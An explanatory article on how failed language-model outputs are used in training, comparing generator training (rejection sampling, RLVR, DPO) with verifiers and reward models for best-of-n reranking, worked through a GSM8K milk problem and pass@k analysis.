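# Training on failed model outputs: improving the generator or only a reward model used for reranking

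## Two uses for a model's wrong answers

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Two runs on the same problem can therefore follow different steps and reach different answers. Developers use this variation when they train models to reason. They collect problems whose answers they know, have the model attempt each one several times, and use a program to mark every attempt right or wrong.

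Many of a model's attempts at a problem fail. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models on weather questions, 31.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full credit with the required tool in use, as did 55.0% of a 27-billion-parameter model's. The failed attempts took computing power to produce too, and developers can use them in two ways. They can train a second model, called the verifier or reward model, to score how likely a solution is to be right, then use its scores to choose among new answers. Or they can change the model that wrote the answers, called the generator (or "policy" in reinforcement learning), so that it makes such mistakes less often.

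### Eight attempts at one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that much of the later research uses. In one of them, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some of it at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? She got 50 gallons this morning, which makes 200 in total. She therefore sold 176 gallons and earned $616.

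Suppose a model makes eight attempts:

| Attempt | What happens in it | Final answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct solution | 616 | right |
| 2 | Forgets the 24 unsold gallons | 700 | wrong |
| 3 | Correct solution | 616 | right |
| 4 | Takes the 18 gallons off yesterday evening's figure | 665 | wrong |
| 5 | Leaves out this morning's milk | 441 | wrong |
| 6 | Forgets the 24 unsold gallons | 700 | wrong |
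| 7 | Adds 18 gallons where it should subtract | 742 | wrong |
| 8 | Correct solution | 616 | right |

The marks in the last column come from a program that extracts the final number and compares it with an answer key. For code, the usual check is to run it against unit tests (small trials with known results), and for formal mathematics a proof checker such as Lean verifies the proof. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such checks, also covers language models that judge a response against a reference answer.

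All of these make mistakes, in both directions. A false positive is a bad solution that passes. An attempt that wrote 200 − 24 = 166 and then 166 × 3.50 = 616 would contain two arithmetic errors and still get full marks, and Cobbe and colleagues accept that some of their "right" labels are of this kind. A false negative is a good solution that fails, often because the model wrote the answer in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) traces many such failures to the hand-written rules that decide when two expressions are equivalent, which stumble over things like a change of units. The size of the problem depends heavily on the software: *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) fed four checkers the same rewritten but equivalent answers, and they accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of them. The key can be wrong as well. Another of the GSM8K problems that Cobbe and colleagues print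 as an example, about sodas at a party, has 11 as its official answer although the numbers in the problem give 14, so a model that solves it properly fails. (They estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors this serious.)

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found "wrong" verdicts substantially more reliable than "right" ones across several types of check. That makes sense for an incomplete set of unit tests, since a failed test exposes a bug but code that passes a few tests may still have others. Matching final answers against a key can easily make the opposite error and mark correct answers wrong, as the four checkers did.

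### Training on the three, or on all eight

The simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, discards the five wrong attempts and trains the model on the three right ones. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that a model gives to a set of example answers.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned the idea into a loop. Their generator attempted every problem in a training set, and they fine-tuned the original model on the attempts that reached the right answer. The improved model then produced the next batch of attempts, and they repeated this until performance levelled off. The final model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

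Zelikman and colleagues said explicitly that the loop wastes wrong attempts. Seen as reinforcement learning, it gives a right attempt a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0, then multiplies the training update from each attempt by its reward. A wrong attempt therefore contributes nothing, and the loop stalls on problems that the model never solves. Their remedy, "rationalization", shows the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads there, and then trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. This uses the fact that the model failed on a problem but still discards the failed text.

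In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried a one-pass version, which they named RFT. They drew 100 attempts per GSM8K problem, dropped the wrong ones, and kept one right attempt for each distinct list of equations. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model went from 35.9% to 41.7% on the test problems. The number of distinct right attempts mattered more than the total. The 7-billion model produced 53.3 right attempts per problem on average, of which 5.25 were distinct. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7, of which only 2.78 were distinct, and its accuracy did not improve. When the researchers pooled right attempts from several models, the 7-billion model reached 49.3%. Mrs. Lim's three correct solutions might well contain the same four equations, in which case RFT would keep only one of the eight attempts.

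The method is still in regular use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports collecting about 600,000 reasoning samples this way from a partly trained model, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a rejection-sampling stage of about a million examples between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

A verifier can learn from all eight attempts because it needs wrong examples as well as right ones. Cobbe and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a generator, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a separate model to predict the label. A verifier whose training labels depend only on the final answer is called an outcome reward model, while one that scores each step of the reasoning is called a process reward model. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*,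 link the appeal of verifiers to the fact that some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check.

When a new problem arrives, the generator writes n answers, the verifier scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n, or reranking, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) still describes it as widely used. The verifier may well have learned from attempts 2 and 6 that solutions which ignore unsold stock tend to be wrong. The generator has learned nothing from those attempts, so it will leave out the unsold milk as often as before, and the hope is that the verifier will score those answers lower.

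Reranking can be done without a trained verifier. In majority voting, or self-consistency, the system samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per problem and no extra model. They attribute the gain to correct solutions agreeing with one another more than wrong ones do. In the example here, 616 wins with three votes to two for 700. If attempts 4 and 7 had also failed to account for the unsold milk, 700 would have won by four to three, so the method is weakest where a model tends to repeat the same mistake. It also needs answers that software can compare and count, which rules out most essays and many programs.

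The direct use of the five wrong attempts is to train the generator against them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, also sampled eight attempts per problem, with a reward of +1 for a right one and −1 for a wrong one. If π(y|x) is the probability that the generator gives to solution y for problem x, the loss that training tries to reduce is, for each problem,

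$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi(y\mid x) \;+\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y\mid x)$$

The first sum rewards the generator for making right solutions more probable, much as fine-tuning does. The second penalises it for every wrong solution it is likely to write. Training on the model's own fresh attempts with an automatic check as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Another direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pairs a right attempt with a wrong one and raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one. Three right and five wrong attempts give fifteen such pairs. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several gentler options, including placing wrong answers in the prompt and fine-tuning on failures that a teacher model has corrected.

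Direct training has two problems that rejection sampling avoids. The probabilities of all possible solutions must add up to one, so lowering the probability of the five wrong attempts raises the probability of other solutions, and the penalty term alone does not determine which ones. Marking errors also do more harm. If a checker fails a correct solution, rejection sampling only loses an example, while a direct penalty trains the generator to avoid that solution.

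### Counting success

Researchers need separate measures for how good a generator is and how well a system selects among its answers. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right. For the milk problem, the estimate is 3/8. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. At large k, it measures coverage, the set of problems the generator solves at least sometimes.

The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c right ones. Then

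$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, and the five wrong ones make 10 pairs among themselves, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed pass@1 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.375)², which gives 0.61. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It treats the two draws as if the same attempt could come up twice, and on average it comes out too low.

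Chen and colleagues also point out that pass@k is what best-of-k would score if an oracle chose the sample. Real selectors score lower, sometimes much lower. One of their code-writing models solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the test suite chose the sample, but 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A better selector could therefore add up to 33 points with no change to the generator.

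A poor selector can also do harm. Suppose a verifier ranks the eight attempts, giving its top score to attempt 2, which wrongly answers 700 dollars, and its next three scores to the correct solutions. The higher-scored member is right in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so best-of-2 succeeds with probability 0.54, well above the 0.375 of a single sample. But best-of-8 on the same attempts always returns the wrong answer, 700. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns more generally that a larger n can make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

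### What the verifier leaves unchanged

By 2024 some researchers were training verifiers on wrong answers, and others were training the generator itself on pairs of right and wrong attempts. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) pointed out in the related-work section of *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that the verifier work "still only trains the policy using positive data". In *V-STaR*, for instance, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the verifier on both right and wrong attempts but the generator only on the right ones.

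Using failures in training can improve a system's final answers without improving the model that writes them, because a higher best-of-64 score may come entirely from the verifier. A better generator should score higher on a single sample, without reranking, than a generator trained only on the right answers. Setlur and colleagues argue that failures can produce such a gain if the training assigns credit to individual steps.

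The two uses differ in how much computation each query requires. Best-of-n generates n candidates for every query, and the verifier must score them all. Cobbe and colleagues generated and scored 100 solutions to return one. Improving the generator takes extra computation only during training, and the gain appears in the first sample. Yuan and colleagues studied only single answers because they judged that multiple inferences required too much computation for online use. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator to imitate its own best-of-n output, aiming to get the same quality from a single sample.

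Generating n answers need not make the user wait n times as long, because the answers don't depend on one another and a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once. But the batch takes as long as its longest answer, and Jacobson and colleagues note that some answers have to queue when the server is busy.

Once a verifier exists, an operator can use it to rerank a model's answers without retraining the model or having access to its weights. An operator can also combine the two approaches by using a verifier to rerank an improved generator's answers. But a verifier can only choose among the answers it is given, so if all eight attempts at Mrs. Lim's problem had been wrong, even the best verifier would have had to pick a wrong one.

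## What it means for the generator itself to improve

A developer who says that a model "got better at reasoning" may mean one of three things. The whole system, including whatever picks among the samples, may answer better. The generator may answer better on its own in a single sample, which pass@1 measures. Or the generator may solve problems it never solved before, which researchers look for in pass@k at large k. A new verifier can produce only the first kind of improvement, and a generator can become much more reliable without solving any new problems.

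"Never" is imprecise here, because a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so any answer could in principle turn up eventually. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore count a problem as within a model's reach if at least one of a stated number of samples passes the check. That number matters a lot. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, calculates that a model with a 1-in-100 chance per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. At 1 in 10,000, the figure is 2.5%. Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has, for practical purposes, made a new problem solvable, even though the model could already produce the solution in principle.

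### A generator that only becomes reliable

Suppose a generator succeeds half the time on half of the problems and never on the rest. Its pass@1 is 25%. With a perfect verifier, the system reaches 46.9% with four samples per problem and 49.8% with eight. More samples bring it closer to 50% but never above it. Now suppose a developer trains the generator until it always solves the problems it used to solve half the time. It then scores 50% with one sample and no verifier, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that score.

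There is a good case that this generator has improved. Outside the laboratory there is usually no perfect verifier, so most users could never get the 49.8%, but they can get the 50%. Reliability also compounds. A task that requires solving ten of the solvable problems would have succeeded about once in a thousand tries before training, and succeeds every time afterwards. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that because the chance of finishing a chain of reasoning decays exponentially with its length, making single steps more reliable can bring long problems within reach. If each of 20 steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

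The case against is that a user could have got all these right answers from the old model by sampling repeatedly and using a checker. The ceiling also limits further training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of RLVR, samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same holds when every attempt succeeds. The trained generator in the example would therefore learn nothing more from its problems.

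On balance, the generator seems to have improved, since it now does alone what previously took many samples and a perfect judge, but it would be wrong to say it learned to solve new problems.

### How close training comes to reranking

For a problem that the generator solves with probability p, best-of-n with a perfect verifier succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The corresponding result for training comes from the objective that *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives for RLVR with a reward r of 1 or 0:

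$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets its strength. The best possible generator under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the total is one. Right answers thus gain a factor of e^(1/β) and wrong answers a factor of 1. If q is the new chance of success, then

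$$\frac{q}{1-q} \;=\; e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In words, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β).

If p = 0.2, best-of-4 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. Training reaches the same success rate by raising the odds of success from 0.25 to 1.44, a factor of 5.77, which requires β of about 0.57. Reranking with a perfect verifier that breaks ties at random doesn't change the relative frequencies of the right answers, and neither does training, which multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. So for this one problem, the reranked system and the ideally trained generator produce the same answers with the same probabilities.

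Training with a given β matches best-of-4 at only one level of difficulty. On a problem with a 1% success rate, training raises the rate to 5.5% and best-of-4 raises it to 3.9%. With the same β, on a problem that starts at 50%, training reaches 85% and best-of-4 reaches 94%. If the initial success rate p is 0, both leave it at 0.

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as the penalty weight β shrinks, the target distribution approaches that of the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning imitates the same distribution. With no penalty, a generator that always repeats one correct solution earns as much reward as one that keeps all of them, so the reward does not preserve variety.

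Actual training follows the formula only loosely. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows in theory that repeated GRPO updates bring the chance of success to a fixed point above where it started. But this kind of analysis treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. The odds formula implies that two problems with the same p should end up with the same q, and that neither should get worse. Yang found two problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved equally often before reinforcement learning, in 14 of 128 attempts each. Afterward, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

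### Training a generator to imitate its own reranked output

Best-of-n distillation, the method of BOND, trains a generator to match the distribution of answers that best-of-n would return. Sessa and colleagues derived that distribution exactly. Let F(y) be the share of the generator's answers that score below y. When no single answer is very likely, the formula reduces to approximately

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) \;\approx\; n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

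With n = 4, an answer with the top score becomes four times as likely, and an answer with the median score becomes half as likely. No answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of n, so an answer that the generator almost never produces stays rare.

One round of this makes the generator at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting model, according to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026). A developer can repeat the process, and *Faster WIND* (2024) describes versions that update the starting model between rounds. If each round worked perfectly, two rounds of best-of-4 would equal one round of best-of-16, and the success rate on the problem with p = 0.2 would rise from 0.59 after the first round to 0.97 after the second. A problem with p = 0 would still stay at zero.

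The usual reason to train the generator instead of reranking its outputs is the burden that reranking adds at serving time. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains the generator of a live voice system, which can't use reranking because the verifier needs complete candidates and the system has to start speaking before it has any. The method takes the model's lowest-scoring turns in real dialogues, samples alternatives, and trains the generator with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored candidates. The low-scoring outputs therefore change the generator itself, but the scores come from a learned model and include any errors it makes.

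A developer can also keep the reranker and train the generator to work well with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that such a generator learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and produces riskier responses as n grows. This may suit a system that always reranks, but the generator could improve as part of that system while getting worse when sampled only once.

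### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Since 2025 researchers have argued over whether RLVR ever extends coverage or only "sharpens" the base model, making answers it could already give more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started most of the argument by making the case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with the number of samples per problem, k, going up to 1,024. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

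They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate set. All figures are percentages:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
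| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-sample accuracy kept rising while coverage of the held-out problems fell by 5 points. These losses were small compared with the gains, and three of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% on the held-out problems. In a separate comparison, a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model at every k, so the ceiling applies to training on a model's own samples, not to all further training.

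Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives credit for luck, because a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. They used a language model to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and by that stricter measure a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Lucky answers probably explain part of the crossover in mathematics. They can't easily explain the similar results in code, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. Yue and colleagues had also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

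Another reply is that most training runs stop too early. The main example is ProRL, an NVIDIA recipe that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL as evidence that long training can expand what a model can solve, but also reports that progress levels off after about 3,000 steps. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 restarted progress, taking the mathematics score from 61.7 to 63.0. However, that score is a single-sample measure, so it doesn't directly show whether coverage improved.

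Wu and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with the BroRL team, measured coverage on each question, with up to 16,384 samples. Out of about 3,400 questions, one ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Of the 48 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On a hard graph-colouring task, single-sample accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved everything when given 2,048 attempts. Prolonged training does seem to make some new problems solvable, but in this comparison the model lost more than three times as many as it gained.

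Yang's 2026 re-analysis strengthens the evidence that the losses are real but suggests they are less general. The two curves use the same problems, and neighbouring points on each curve reuse the same samples, so a visible crossing may be due to chance. Of nine public models tested at ordinary length limits, only one showed a crossover that passed a proper statistical test, and it failed after correction for the number of comparisons. Yang then tested models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training data, allowing answers of 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL, gained 8 to 11 points at k = 1 and lost about 2 points at k = 128, and both crossovers passed the test. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

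The loss came from a small group of problems. For each of the smaller models, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from occasional success to none in 128 attempts, typically because the model had settled on one wrong answer. Without those 33 problems, the crossover disappears. Yang also trained several models from one base and sampled the hardest of 3,000 problems 4,096 times each. After all 4,096 attempts, four GRPO versions had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, though only one of the four crossovers passed the strict test. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions had solved 24 more than the base model.

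Other results from 2026 conflict, partly because of experiment size. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after RLVR and concludes that the method does not expand what a model can do, but the test had 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also interpret their results as sharpening, because the base model already covered nearly all the problems, though on its face this is a small gain in coverage.

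The clearest gain comes from a less familiar task, writing formal specifications for programs. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model to do this. With 256 samples per problem, the model solved 96.3% of problems after reinforcement learning, against 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, so a larger budget might close more of it. Still, the starting model did worse with 256 samples than the trained model did with eight.

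Training also seems to improve agents that act over many turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. They attribute this largely to better recovery from mistakes late in a task, since the trained agents' individual actions were on average no better.

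Cai and colleagues designed a method to extend the range of problems a model can solve. In each of three rounds, it finds problems at the edge of the model's reach, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were. Because a teacher supplied some of the solutions, this is evidence for combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, not for reinforcement learning alone.

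The evidence best fits the view that the outcome of RLVR depends on how close the base model already is to the task. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this view as the current consensus. On standard mathematics, where base models solve most problems within a few hundred samples, RLVR mainly makes them reliable and may reduce coverage by a few percent. On tasks where the starting model often but not always fails, RLVR can enable it to solve problems that it would not have solved with any realistic amount of sampling.

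### A fair test

To test whether failed outputs improved a generator, a developer can train a second copy of the same starting model on only the correct answers from the same pool of attempts, then compare the two models' single answers without a verifier. Both copies need the same number of training updates and newly sampled attempts. Otherwise, a method that keeps collecting new attempts may perform better because it used more data, regardless of how it used the failed ones.

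Sampling conditions can also decide the result. Base models tend to ramble, and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With an 8,000-token limit, one of Yang's base models ran out on 30.6% of its answers and the trained version on 12.2%, and there was no crossover. With a 32,000-token limit on the same problems, there was a crossover that passed the test. Another base model of the same size failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens, so the trained versions' large lead over it must come partly from having learned to stop. The turn limit matters in the same way for agents. On a grid-navigation game, Zhu and colleagues found that GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 from 61.6% to 72.4% with 70 turns allowed, but lowered it from 30.3% to 28.7% with a quarter as many.

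The report should give pass@1 and the whole pass@k curve, and it should count gained and lost problems separately. Wu and colleagues describe two models that each solved 12 questions on a logic benchmark but had only 10 in common, so the unchanged total hid two gains and two losses. It also helps to test more problems rather than draw more samples for each. In Yang's simulations, about a million samples detected a real loss 88% of the time when spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time when spread over 1,000.

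Finally, the test needs problems from outside the training set, and preferably from outside its subject. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, pass@1 rose between steps 150 and 450 by 16.4 points on the training problems, by 3.2 on held-out problems from the same collection, and by 1.9 on MATH500. A developer who looked only at the training problems would have overestimated the gain on held-out problems about fivefold. MATH500 also consists of mathematics problems, so the 1.9-point gain is little evidence of whether the generator got better at anything else.

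## Training a verifier on right and wrong answers

Reranking leaves the generator unchanged, so the whole gain depends on how well a second model can tell right solutions from wrong ones. The second model learns to make this distinction by training on failed outputs.

### The 2021 recipe

Cobbe and colleagues set out the standard recipe in 2021, using GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained the verifier for a single pass on 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 GSM8K training problems, about 750,000 examples in total, each marked right or wrong.

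The generator trained for only two epochs (passes through the training problems). Longer training kept raising its single-answer accuracy, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, because the model grew overconfident and its solutions became less varied. Reranking needs varied candidates, so the best generator for reranking had trained for less time than the one with the highest single-answer accuracy.

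The verifier is also a language model, with a small addition that outputs a score. Cobbe and colleagues trained it to predict whether a solution is right and, at the same time, to predict the next token of a solution, as the generator does. Dropping the second task made the verifier worse. They also had it predict after every token, instead of only at the end, whether the full solution was right. This version learned more slowly but eventually performed better, perhaps because it had to judge the reasoning throughout and could not just memorise final answers.

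With 100 candidates per test problem, the 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. But generating 100 solutions with the small model takes more than three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, not counting the verifier's computation.

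With small training sets, using a verifier was no better than fine-tuning alone. Cobbe and colleagues thought the verifier memorised the right answers before it learned anything general about reasoning. Larger verifiers needed fewer training problems to outperform fine-tuning, but a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Because small verifiers worked so well, the researchers suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues.

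### Why the loss needs wrong answers

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, give the usual training loss for a verifier, binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here N is the number of labelled solutions, y_i is 1 if solution i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p_i is the verifier's estimate of the probability that it is right. (Cobbe and colleagues used squared error by default and found that the choice made a negligible difference.)

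If a developer trains the verifier only on right solutions, every y_i is 1, the second term is zero, and the loss is the average of −log p_i. A verifier that outputs 1 for every solution brings this loss to zero, the lowest possible value. But it gives all candidates the same score, so reranking with it is no better than picking one at random.

When the training set includes all eight attempts at Mrs. Lim's milk problem, a constant score of 1 makes the loss infinite, because log(1 − p) falls without limit as p approaches 1. The best constant score is now 3/8, the share of right attempts, and its loss is 0.66. To do better, the verifier has to use something in the text that distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones. A verifier that gives 0.8 to the three right attempts and 0.2 to the five wrong ones has a loss of 0.22.

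Other losses compare solutions directly. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) add up −log σ(r_i − r_j) over pairs of a right solution i and a wrong solution j, where r is the verifier's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the scores of right solutions rise relative to those of wrong ones. The researchers collected solutions from ten models to each of 32,000 problems and discarded every problem on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. *V-STaR* also trains its verifier on pairs, using the DPO loss.

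### Scoring each step

A label based on the final answer shows that a solution failed but not where. Attempt 2 at the milk problem has the correct amounts for this morning (50 gallons) and in total (200 gallons), but then wrongly treats all 200 gallons as sold. An outcome reward model is given the single label "wrong" for the whole text and has to learn from many other examples which part was wrong.

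Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label the steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels (positive, negative or neutral) on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The labellers stopped at the first incorrect step. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, but 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, so labelling whole solutions would have marked many correct steps as wrong.

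Most of those solutions were wrong because the researchers preferred to show labellers wrong solutions that their current best verifier had scored highly. Each of these must contain a mistake that the verifier had missed. In a simulation with smaller models, labelling examples chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling examples chosen at random.

The process reward model trained on these labels predicts, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities. If the model gives the steps of attempt 2 scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, the solution scores 0.09, while a correct solution with four steps at 0.95 scores 0.81. However, multiplying the probabilities penalizes longer solutions, so one with twenty steps at 0.95 scores only 0.36.

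This process reward model picked a right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems when choosing among solutions from a generator based on GPT-4. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process model's lead over both grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

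This comparison was not quite fair, because the two verifiers trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models, using the large process model in place of human labellers so that both verifiers could train on the same solutions. The verifier trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Earlier research on grade-school problems had found little difference between the two types of label, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that research using far fewer step labels.

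### Estimating step labels by finishing the solution

Human step labels are expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with automatic estimates. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model called the completer finish it eight times, and checked the final answers. A "hard" label counts the step as good if any completion reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label is the fraction of completions that do. They then trained the process model on these labels with the same cross-entropy loss, summed over steps.

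With 256 candidates per problem, process models trained this way beat both outcome models and voting. For a 70-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K, voting scored 88.0%, the outcome model 91.8% and the process model 93.2%. On the harder MATH problems, the scores for the same generator were 39.4%, 40.4% and 44.5%, so the process model's lead over the outcome model grew from 1.4 points to 4.1.

The labels contain errors in both directions. If each completion from a wrong step has a 10% chance of still reaching the right answer, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the wrong step will get a good label. If each completion from a correct step on a hard problem has only a 5% chance of success, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the correct step will get a bad label. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found the hard labels 86% accurate with four completions.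 Accuracy fell with more completions, which fits the first kind of error.

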